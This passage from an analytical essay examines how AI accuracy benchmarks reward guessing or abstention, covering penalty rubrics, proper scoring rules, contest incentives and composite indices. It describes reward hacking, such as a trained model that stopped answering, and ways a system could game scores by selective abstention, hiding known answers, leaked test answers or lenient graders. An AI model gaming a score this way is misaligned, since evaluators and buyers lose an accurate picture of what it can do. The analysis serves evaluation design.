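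Kalai, Nachum and colleagues apply this thinking to AI in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The four authors, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that confident errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen them cannot work them out. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

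Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers choose between models using tests that give no credit for this. If a system has a chance *p* of being right, answering scores *p* on average under plain accuracy and abstaining scores zero, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

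On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The traditional remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. The expected score from answering is then

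p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the guessing threshold, the chance of being right above which answering pays better than abstaining.

| Penalty L | Guessing threshold | Expected score for answering when 70% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so it rewards any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

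Kalai and colleagues propose telling the system the penalty for a wrong answer. They call a question an open rubric if it makes clear how the grader will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the question would include a statement that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the system should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. With no penalty, the question would include an instruction to make a best guess.

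If a test doesn't state the penalty for errors, the result depends partly on what penalty a system assumes. When the researchers told both OpenAI models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had seemed less accurate earlier because it abstained more often. In AA-Omniscience, systems are told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better.

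### The experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method for reducing errors. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method was a simple consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It submits the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

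In the table below, each cell gives a model's average score without the check and then with it.

| | L = 0, rubric not stated | L = 1, rubric not stated | L = 0, open rubric | L = 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
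| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, but its wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14% (the first column minus the second). Many users would welcome that trade, but a developer that cared about its place in an accuracy ranking would have to reject it.

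With open rubrics, the check raised the scores of all four models. At L = 0, though, the researchers changed the method. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The improvement there shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining does.

The second column suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it. Subtracting a point for each error, without telling the models, was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four. Even without the check, announcing the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, because the model made better decisions about when to answer. Announcing the scoring rule also gave a fairer measure of cautious models' knowledge, as Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

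The models did much worse with higher stakes. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had abstained on every question, although the questions stated the scoring. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. The check improved their scores at these penalties too.

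The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward developers for using a check like this one. Most developers would probably respond by training a model to do well on open rubrics, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. The check also needs extra computation, since the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers, and the researchers didn't adjust for this.

### Whether one penalty can suit everyone

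One objection is that users almost never state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that, if the scoring reflected the context, such questions could still test whether a system can judge how serious an error would be. They admit, however, that different harms are hard to compare.

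A business can avoid this problem more easily, because it can write the penalty into its system's standing instructions. A law firm could tell its assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, and the lawyers would never need to mention the threshold. The firm should therefore want to measure how well the assistant follows a stated threshold. The objection is stronger for a general chatbot, since good behavior under an open rubric might not carry over to conversations where nobody mentions scoring.

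A related objection is that no single penalty is right for every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less damage than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. The choice of penalty can also change which system scores higher. Claude Fable 5.1 only matched its predecessor, Fable 5, on net score, because its extra right answers came with as many extra wrong ones. With the same answers and a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would have scored about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4, while any penalty below 1 would have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

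In reply, Kalai and colleagues propose testing each system at several penalties. This works well with an equivalent form of their rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns the guessing threshold *t*. With a penalty of L = 3, for example, abstaining earns 0.75.

Imagine a test that uses every threshold between 0 and 1 equally often. A system with confidence *r* in its answer will answer when *t* is below *r* and abstain when it is above. If *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score on the question is

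r × x + (1 − r²)/2 = ½ × (1 + x − (r − x)²)

The last term is the Brier penalty. Averaged over many questions, the score is therefore (1 + accuracy − Brier penalty) / 2, which rewards a system both for answering correctly and for reporting confidence that matches its accuracy.

The combined score needs both the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty. Brier's forecasters had no influence on the weather, but an AI system chooses the answer whose correctness it then has to predict. If the Brier penalty were the whole score, a system could get a perfect result every time by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Kalai and colleagues notice a similar weakness in calibration error, which measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. A system that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of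 zero. Under the combined score, an honest system with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of (1 + p²)/2. This rises with *p*, so the system always does better by giving its best answer.

Using every threshold equally often is still a judgment about which uses matter, and a hospital would want more weight on the high thresholds. A publisher could avoid choosing by reporting the result at each penalty, but a buyer who wants a ranking would still have to pick a penalty.

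A system can also be honest by giving a hedged answer, such as "I would guess 1963, but I'm not sure". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such answers do not fit well into their three categories. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that takes into account how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It adapts 12 existing benchmarks and tests six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score, which the paper interprets as a strong tendency to hallucinate.

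### Can a system win by abstaining?

Once a scoring rule penalizes errors, a system can game it by abstaining. In the first AA-Omniscience table, a system that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth of 36. A user who consults no system also gets zero. If a wrong answer really does as much harm as a right answer does good, someone with questions like these would have been better off with no system than with any that scored below zero, so the table was correct and those systems were poor. A buyer who finds this absurd probably believes that errors do less harm than that, and should use a smaller penalty.

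Abstaining from every question is also of limited use, because it can never score above zero and the highest net score is now 67. It is more of a problem when penalties are large, as in the *Nature* experiment, where it would have beaten all four models. A publisher can guard against it by showing the share of questions each system attempted.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a model that stopped answering during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on how many cases the model cited, how much legal jargon it used and how long its response was. It did not depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether that answer was correct.

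On 320 test questions, the share of responses that contained an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9% after training, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy when the model answered fell from 54.2% to 20%, so it is unclear from the study whether the model had kept its ability.

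Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. They prove that never answering is the best policy under a reward of this kind if the model can produce equally impressive text with or without an answer. But they also offer a more mundane explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. In the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens long. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have reached the limit before giving its answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which, but they have not yet done so.

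The study is weak evidence against error penalties, because its reward contained neither a penalty nor any credit for being right. It is better evidence that letting a model abstain without penalty is dangerous when the reward is for something other than correctness. Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding a reward for correctness, but a small one wouldn't be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their scale, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to be worth more than 2 for a short reply to match them.

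Their results also reveal a weakness in the net score. During training they recorded the equivalent of the net score without using it in the reward, and it stayed close to zero throughout. On yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random and one that never answers both score zero on average, so the measure could barely reflect the change from one to the other.

On the 320 test questions, the model's net score fell only slightly, from about 10 before training to 3 afterwards, even though the model had almost stopped answering. With a penalty of 3, its score would have risen from −70 to about −4. A reader who saw only that change would think that training had greatly improved the model. That might be true for someone who would act on every wrong answer, but most buyers would want to know that the model now answers one question in nine.

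No choice of penalty helps against contamination. A system that has memorized the test answers is right and confident, so it gets full marks at every threshold. Changing the scoring rule changes when a system should answer, given what it knows, but does not check where that knowledge came from or whether it extends to other questions.

### When only first place pays

Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters want the best possible expected score, but in a ranking they may care more about beating everyone else. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how such forecasters can improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs.

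Suppose two people forecast the same event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. Anna believes that the chance of the event is 0.8, and Ben believes that it is 0.9. If both report honestly, Ben wins if the event happens and Anna wins if it doesn't, so Anna thinks she has only a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 80%. Her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

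In 2017 the data-science site Kaggle held a contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained that he had modeled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were, instead of submitting his best estimate of the probabilities.

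Witkowski and colleagues prove that no forecasting contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities that someone could report, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins. They propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which better forecasts give a higher chance of winning.

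The details of the lottery matter. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total would give odds that add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, and this would again tempt people to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues instead compare each score with the average of the others. If there are *n* forecasters and all scores lie between 0 and 1, with higher being better, each one's chance of winning is

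(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Forecasters cannot affect their rivals' scores, so they can improve their own chances only by raising their own expected score, and under a strictly proper rule they do this by reporting honestly.

We can check this with Anna and Ben, taking 1 minus the Brier penalty as the score. If Anna honestly says 0.8, her chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, or 50.5% overall by her own beliefs. If she says 0.95, her overall chance drops to 49.4%, so exaggerating no longer helps. But the lottery is now close to a coin toss, so it is not much use for finding the better forecaster.

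For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as learning about one event would not change their beliefs about the others.

An accuracy index could in principle do the same, with a small lottery for every question. The drawback would be greatest among close competitors. If two systems differed by one point on a 3,000-question test, the higher-scoring one would win only about 70% of the time. Publishers may also find it hard to explain to buyers why first place depends on chance. *WOMAC* (2025), which proposes a different contest mechanism, notes that the earlier alternatives all gave up a deterministic winner to achieve honesty. Monroe, Thilagar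 and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, observe that organizers rarely use such mechanisms.

One reason may be a widespread belief that the problem disappears when there are enough events. Monroe and colleagues show that this isn't always true. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by giving forecasts less extreme than their beliefs, since this makes their score less variable and protects their lead. In one of their examples, a forecaster knows that each of at least 32 events has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. The expert is more likely to win by saying 70% than by staying close to the truth. But they also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a realistic chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts very well.

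Even a modest change to a proper rule can make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. When the underlying rule is Brier's score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

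On AA-Omniscience, the equivalent of an extreme forecast is answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. Suppose a system's net score is 10 correct answers below its rival's, which is about a third of a point on a test of 3,000 questions. It would normally abstain on 300 of the questions because its chance of being right on each is 48%. If it abstains, it stays behind. If it answers them all, it falls another 12 answers behind on average, but has about a 9% chance of overtaking the rival, assuming its errors are independent. If its chance of being right on those questions were 40%, it would almost never overtake the rival. A developer ranked by net score is therefore tempted to guess only when its system is close behind the one above and nearly as likely to be right as wrong. The temptation is weaker still if buyers also consider systems that come second or third.

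## The view that several indices can hold one another in check

A better penalty changes when a system should answer, but the ranking still depends on one number. Some researchers would rather publish several numbers, chosen so that a trick that improves one makes another worse. AA-Omniscience already has such a pair in accuracy and hallucination rate. Guessing raises both, and abstaining from every question brings both down to zero, so a reader who checks both measures will notice either trick.

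The table below illustrates how well this works, using an invented system that gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. The first row shows its original scores, and the other rows show its scores after various changes.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 30 |
| It guesses instead of abstaining, and 10% of the guesses are right | 53 | 47 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
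| It abstains from everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| It learns 10 answers it used to get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50 |
| It learns 10 answers it used to abstain on | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| It trains on leaked answers to a random half of the test | 75 | 10 | 15 | 40% | 65 |
| The grader accepts half of its wrong answers | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50 |

The pair makes guessing and blanket abstention easy to detect, but real progress is harder to interpret. When the system learns ten answers that it used to abstain on, its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though it makes no more mistakes, because the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. A careful reader would therefore also check the share of all questions answered wrongly, which stays at 20%.

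The last two rows show the main weakness of this approach. Leaked answers raise accuracy by 25 points without changing the hallucination rate, so neither measure reveals the leak. If the leak mostly covered questions the system used to get wrong, the hallucination rate would improve as well. A grader that accepts half of the wrong answers produces exactly the same scores as real learning. No combination of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score could distinguish the two cases, because all three are calculated from the same grades on the same questions.

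### The case for a slate of measures

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several measures and advise against combining them into a single score. They quote Andrew Likierman, who wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". Likierman gives the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on billable hours alone but switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, client service and mentoring. He also cites the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank, which measures performance over three time horizons.

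These examples illustrate the idea but are not evidence that it works, since Thomas and Uminsky don't report whether gaming fell at either company. They also want organizations to combine metrics with users' own accounts and to involve the people the metrics affect, because nobody can know in advance which metrics will capture what users experience.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) makes a more cautious case. A university that judged researchers by conference attendance would do better to use several measures, such as conference invitations, accepted papers, funding and time spent on research. Manheim expects this to "mitigate some of the potential issues". An earlier version, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), gives a simpler example. Height is a poor measure of basketball ability. A weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience is better, but it is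 only a partial solution unless we know what causes someone to play well.

Using more measures also has drawbacks. Manheim points out that people may respond less to a complex metric, and that it can be expensive for everyone involved. If the people choosing the metrics disagree about the goal, their compromise may not measure anything coherent. An accuracy index has this problem to some extent, because a hospital and a trivia app need different things from an AI system.

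The 2020 version also recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people will game a metric before introducing it. A publisher choosing a set of indices could list the tricks it expects, such as guessing, abstaining, training on leaked answers and matching the grader's preferred format, and check that each one worsens the score on at least one index. If a trick doesn't, the publisher would need another index or another kind of protection.

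An extra index can keep the others in check only if it measures the right thing. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want evaluators to publish a profile of each system instead of a ranking. A profile could show that one system is more accurate than another but worse at judging its own confidence. They warn, however, that a system can learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting better at knowing when it is wrong. To check an index of accuracy, an index of caution would therefore have to measure whether the system is more cautious when it is more likely to make a mistake, rather than count cautious phrases.

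### Indices that fail together

Averaging several indices helps most when their errors are unrelated. Take the earlier model of a score as quality plus error. If each of *n* indices has an error with variance *v*, and any two of the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then the error in their average has a variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If quality and each index's error have the same variance, half of a lead on a single index is real. With four indices whose errors are independent, 80% of it is real. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for four indices is only 62%, and adding more indices can never raise it above 67%.

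The Intelligence Index, a composite published by Artificial Analysis, shows how errors could become correlated. According to the methodology for version 5.0.1, one AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades three of the nine tests: AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) and GDP.pdf (tasks based on long professional documents). Together these make up 30% of the index. If GPT-5.6 Luna scored answers in a particular style too highly, a developer could raise all three scores by training for that style. There is no sign that anyone has done so, and comparing a short answer with a reference answer leaves fairly little room for scoring it too highly. Other tests in the index, such as Terminal-Bench, run programs to check the result, so a flaw in the grading model wouldn't affect them.

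Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose a way to measure how easily a set of metrics can be gamed. They study organizations that train a shared model without pooling their data and receive rewards based on metrics. Their manipulability index is the largest gain in the metric that a participant can get for each unit of welfare lost. By this standard, an additional index is useful if it blocks the form of gaming with the highest ratio of gain to welfare lost. Adding the hallucination rate to accuracy greatly reduces the gain from blind guessing but barely affects the gain from leaked answers. So far they have tested their approach only in simulations and on a simple image-recognition task.

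### Work that no index measures

Even a set of indices that nobody cheats on can do harm, because people may neglect what the indices don't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

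In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the rest. An employer should therefore offer weaker rewards for an easily measured task when another important task is hard to measure. In some cases, a fixed salary is better than any bonus.

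A small version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a developer puts effort *a* into exam facts and effort *b* into careful behavior in long conversations. It earns rewards of w₁ and w₂ per unit of effort, and its cost is (a² + b²)/2 + s·a·b. A positive *s* means that the two kinds of work compete. The developer maximizes its reward minus its cost by choosing

a = (w₁ − s·w₂) / (1 − s²)

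b = (w₂ − s·w₁) / (1 − s²)

When s = 0.5 and both rewards are 1, the developer puts 0.67 units of effort into each kind of work. If an index of exam facts becomes popular and doubles w₁, effort on exam facts triples to 2 units and effort on conversations falls to zero. If a second index then doubles w₂, the developer puts 1.33 units into each, twice the starting amount.

This is the economic argument for publishing more than one index, but it also explains why more indices may not be enough. Suppose there is a third kind of work that no index measures. It is as valuable to customers as the other two, and it competes with them for the developer's effort as much as they compete with each other. With all three rewards at 1, the developer puts equal effort into each. When the two indices double the rewards for exam facts and conversations, the developer stops working on the third kind.

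All this depends on *s* being positive. If *s* = −0.5, the two kinds of work help each other, and doubling the reward for exam facts raises effort on conversations from 2 to 2.67. Better training data could have this effect. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is therefore strongest for work that competes for the same staff and computing time, such as writing training examples for one test format.

### How much weight a manipulable score should have

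Anyone who combines several indices has to decide how much each should count. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain why weighting each index by how well it has predicted reliability in the past gives too much weight to scores that are easy to game. In their model, people manipulate a score more when it has more influence on decisions, and some people are better at manipulating than others. These differences in skill make the score less informative, because the decision maker can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from everyone's score.

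In a simple version of the model, a buyer estimates a system's quality by multiplying its score by a weight *β*. The developer responds to this weight, so that

Score = quality + β × gaming skill

Let quality and gaming skill be independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The buyer's estimate then misses the true quality by β² × gaming skill − (1 − β) × quality, so the average squared error is

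(1 − β)² + β⁴

| How the buyer chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps updating the weight to fit the latest data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before anyone gamed the score, it equaled quality, so a weight of 1 would have been right. Once developers respond to that weight, a buyer who uses it does no better than one who ignores the score. A buyer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data will settle at 0.68, the weight that best predicts quality given the amount of gaming it causes.

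The buyer can do better still by setting the weight slightly below the best-fitting one. A small reduction from that point barely affects how well the estimate fits the current scores, but it gives developers less reason to game the scores, so the scores become more informative. In this example, the average squared error falls by about 9%.

Sticking to the lower weight is hard because, once developers have prepared for a weight of 0.59, the best prediction from the resulting scores uses a weight of 0.74. A buyer who switches to 0.74 will find more gaming next time. A publisher can help by fixing the weights of a composite index in advance. Also publishing the component scores, as Thomas and Uminsky would want, lets readers spot tricks, but it weakens the publisher's commitment because buyers can reweight the scores however they like.

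### Four ways to combine two scores

A publisher that does want a single ranking also has to choose a formula. Consider two invented systems, Maple and Birch, and a third that never answers. For each one we combine accuracy with 1 minus the hallucination rate, so that higher is better on both. There are four common ways to do it:

- A **weighted sum** adds the scores after multiplying each by its weight. A gain on one score can always make up for a loss on the other, at a fixed rate.
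- A **geometric mean** of two scores is the square root of their product. A given loss does more damage to a low score than to a high one, and a zero on either score makes the result zero.
- The **minimum** counts only the lower score.
- A **gate** gives zero if a condition fails and otherwise leaves the score alone. Here the score is accuracy, and the condition is a hallucination rate of at most 50%.

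| | Maple | Birch | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| 100 minus hallucination rate | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Weighted sum (equal weights)** | 60.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 |
| **Geometric mean** | 56.6 | 57.4 | 0 |
| **Minimum** | 40 | 55 | 0 |
| **Gate** | 0 | 55 | 0 |

Maple wins under the weighted sum and loses under the other three formulas. The weighted sum is also the only one that gives any credit to the system that never answers, and it scores that system surprisingly close to the other two.

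The stricter formulas are not necessarily better. Three of the four formulas put Birch first, yet Maple is the better system for anyone whose questions resemble the test, because it is right more often and wrong less often. Maple gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers 60% of the other 20 wrongly, which makes 12 wrong answers. Birch gets 55 right and answers 40% of the other 45 wrongly, which makes 18.

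The denominator of the hallucination rate is again the cause. If we replace that rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly, the second scores become 88 for Maple and 82 for Birch, and Maple wins under all four formulas. Birch would still be a reasonable choice for a buyer whose questions are mostly too hard for either system, because it is more likely to abstain on those.

The formulas also give developers different incentives. Under a minimum, developers have no reason to game the higher score or to improve it. A gate heavily penalizes one kind of failure, but a developer gains nothing by improving further on that measure once its system has passed. A developer whose system passes comfortably could even let it guess more often until it only just passes. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in measurement can decide whether a system gets full credit or none.

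### A gate for legal work

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses a gate. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, wrote 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, an AI system reads a set of case documents and writes a document a lawyer would need, such as a memo or deposition summary. Three AI models grade the work against 44 to 90 criteria.

To get full credit for a task, a system has to satisfy every criterion in the view of all three graders. There is also a separate check for material hallucinations, which are false claims that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. One AI model lists suspicious claims, and a second tries to dismiss each of them by going back to the documents. If even one material hallucination remains, the task scores zero. Four entries from the current leaderboard show the effect:

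| | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (1st) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full (4th) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (10th) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (11th) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied more criteria than any other system in the top 15 but came only tenth. If its hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, about 81% of the tasks would contain at least one, and the gate would void them. GPT-6 Astra almost never hallucinated, but it missed more criteria and so got nearly the same score. A law firm would want to know whether the system it was buying tended to hallucinate or to miss criteria, and it can't learn this from the gated score alone.

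The two conditions are useful together because the easiest ways to pass one make it harder to pass the other. A memo with many specific claims is likely to satisfy more criteria but also has more chances to include something false, while a vague memo is safer but will miss criteria. Abandoning the task doesn't help, since that scores zero.

According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, however, the gate compares the work only with the case documents and does not test citations to statutes or earlier court decisions. A system could invent a precedent and still pass, unless one of the criteria happened to cover it. A single false alarm by the checker also makes a system fail the whole task.

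The first version of the benchmark had no gate. At launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 led with full marks on 14.2% of tasks. Harvey's studies then found that hallucinations strongly affected which of two otherwise thorough pieces of work legal experts preferred, and Artificial Analysis added the gate in version 1.1. The tasks and graders changed at the same time, so comparing the old and new scores would not isolate the gate's effect.

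### Accuracy and hallucination in the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index uses a weighted sum. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, with AA-Omniscience making up 15% of the total. Accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With *A* and *H* as fractions, the test therefore contributes

10 × A + 5 × (1 − H)

points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. Accuracy by itself rewards every guess, and the hallucination rate by itself gives a system with no wrong answers no reason to risk one. We can work out the threshold for the two together.

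Ignore partial answers, and suppose that a system has answered a share *k* of the questions correctly, has no wrong answers and has abstained on the rest. It now considers guessing on one more question, where its chance of being right is *p*. Measured per question:

1. The guess raises accuracy by *p* on average, which is worth 10p.
2. It adds 1 − p wrong answers on average. The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the share of questions that the system didn't get right, which is 1 − k, so the cost is 5(1 − p)/(1 − k).
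3. The guess pays if 10p is greater than 5(1 − p)/(1 − k), which simplifies to

p > 1 / (3 − 2k)

| What counts | Chance of being right above which a guess pays |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0% |
| Net score | 50% |
| Hallucination rate alone | Never |
| Intelligence Index weights, k = 0 | 33% |
| Intelligence Index weights, k = 0.5 | 50% |
| Intelligence Index weights, k = 0.8 | 71% |

When a system has already answered half of the questions correctly, the weights create the same incentive as the net score. But the threshold rises as systems improve. One error adds 2 points to the hallucination rate when 50 of 100 questions are left, and 5 points when only 20 are left. A fixed pair of weights therefore pushes strong systems to be more cautious than weak ones.

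Real systems already have some wrong answers, and this raises the threshold further. If the current hallucination rate is *H*, the same calculation gives

p > 1 / (3 − 2k − H)

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' ranking, has an accuracy of 79% and a hallucination rate of about 57%. The formula therefore gives it a threshold of about 118%, so even an answer that is certain to be right lowers its score. With 79 questions out of 100 right and 12 wrong, it scores 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it correctly answers one more question that it used to abstain on, it scores 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00.

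No developer would hide what its system knows for 0.04 points, but a larger gain could be worth it. Suppose Fable 5.2 abstained on ten questions that it now answers with a 70% success rate. It would then have 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Its contribution to the Intelligence Index would rise to about 10.6 points, while its net score would fall from 67 to 63. Half a point could matter, since the top two systems were one point apart when version 5 launched. A second index would help here, because anyone who also checked the net score would see it fall.

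A small change to the formula would remove the oddity. If the 5% depended on wrong answers as a share of all questions, the threshold would be one third for every system, and a correct answer would always raise the score. Switching to a geometric mean of accuracy and 1 minus the hallucination rate would not help, because one more correct answer would still lower Fable 5.2's score.

### The system that never answers

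A system that always abstains collects 5 of the 15 points, all of them for its hallucination rate of zero. Some real systems would have done worse. With the weights of version 5, the accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81% that Jackson and colleagues measured for GPT-5 give

10 × 0.39 + 5 × 0.19 = 4.85

This is only an illustration, since it applies weights from October 2026 to scores on the original test from November 2025, but it shows that GPT-5 could have gained 0.15 points by refusing to answer anything. Blanket abstention scores higher than answering whenever a system's hallucination rate is more than twice its accuracy. That cannot happen to a system with an accuracy above 50%, so the loophole matters mainly for small models. MiniCPM5-1B came close to using it, whether by design or not. The 1% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed for it would add 4.95 points to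 its score before counting any correct answers.

The other 85 points of the index are a check on this, because they come from eight tests of coding, science, office work and academic questions in which a system that does nothing scores zero or close to it. Such a system would score about 5 out of 100 overall, while Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when version 5 launched, scored 58. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it had given a reason for treating these areas differently: a system should never make up a fact, but in coding an attempt that may fail can still be useful.

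Some of these tests also reward caution without rewarding inaction. In AutomationBench-AA, systems carry out office tasks in simulated business software. A system scores zero on a task if it does something forbidden, and otherwise its score is the share of objectives it completed. A system that does nothing also scores zero, because it completes no objectives. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the system looked up the solution. In both tests, avoiding bad behavior is a condition for getting credit, while in the AA-Omniscience part of the index it earns credit directly.

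The check works less well if a system abstains selectively. A developer could train a small model to write code and handle documents as usual but abstain on short factual questions. If the model had an accuracy of 10% and a hallucination rate of 60%, this would raise AA-Omniscience's contribution to its composite score from 3 points to 5 without affecting its coding scores. HLE-Diamond would offer some protection, because half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge and abstaining earns no credit. But its instructions call for an answer and a confidence score, while those of AA-Omniscience state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, so a system could learn to guess on the first and abstain on the second. The simplest safeguard is to publish the accuracy score next to the composite, where readers would easily notice a result of 0%.

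## The view that the test itself must be protected

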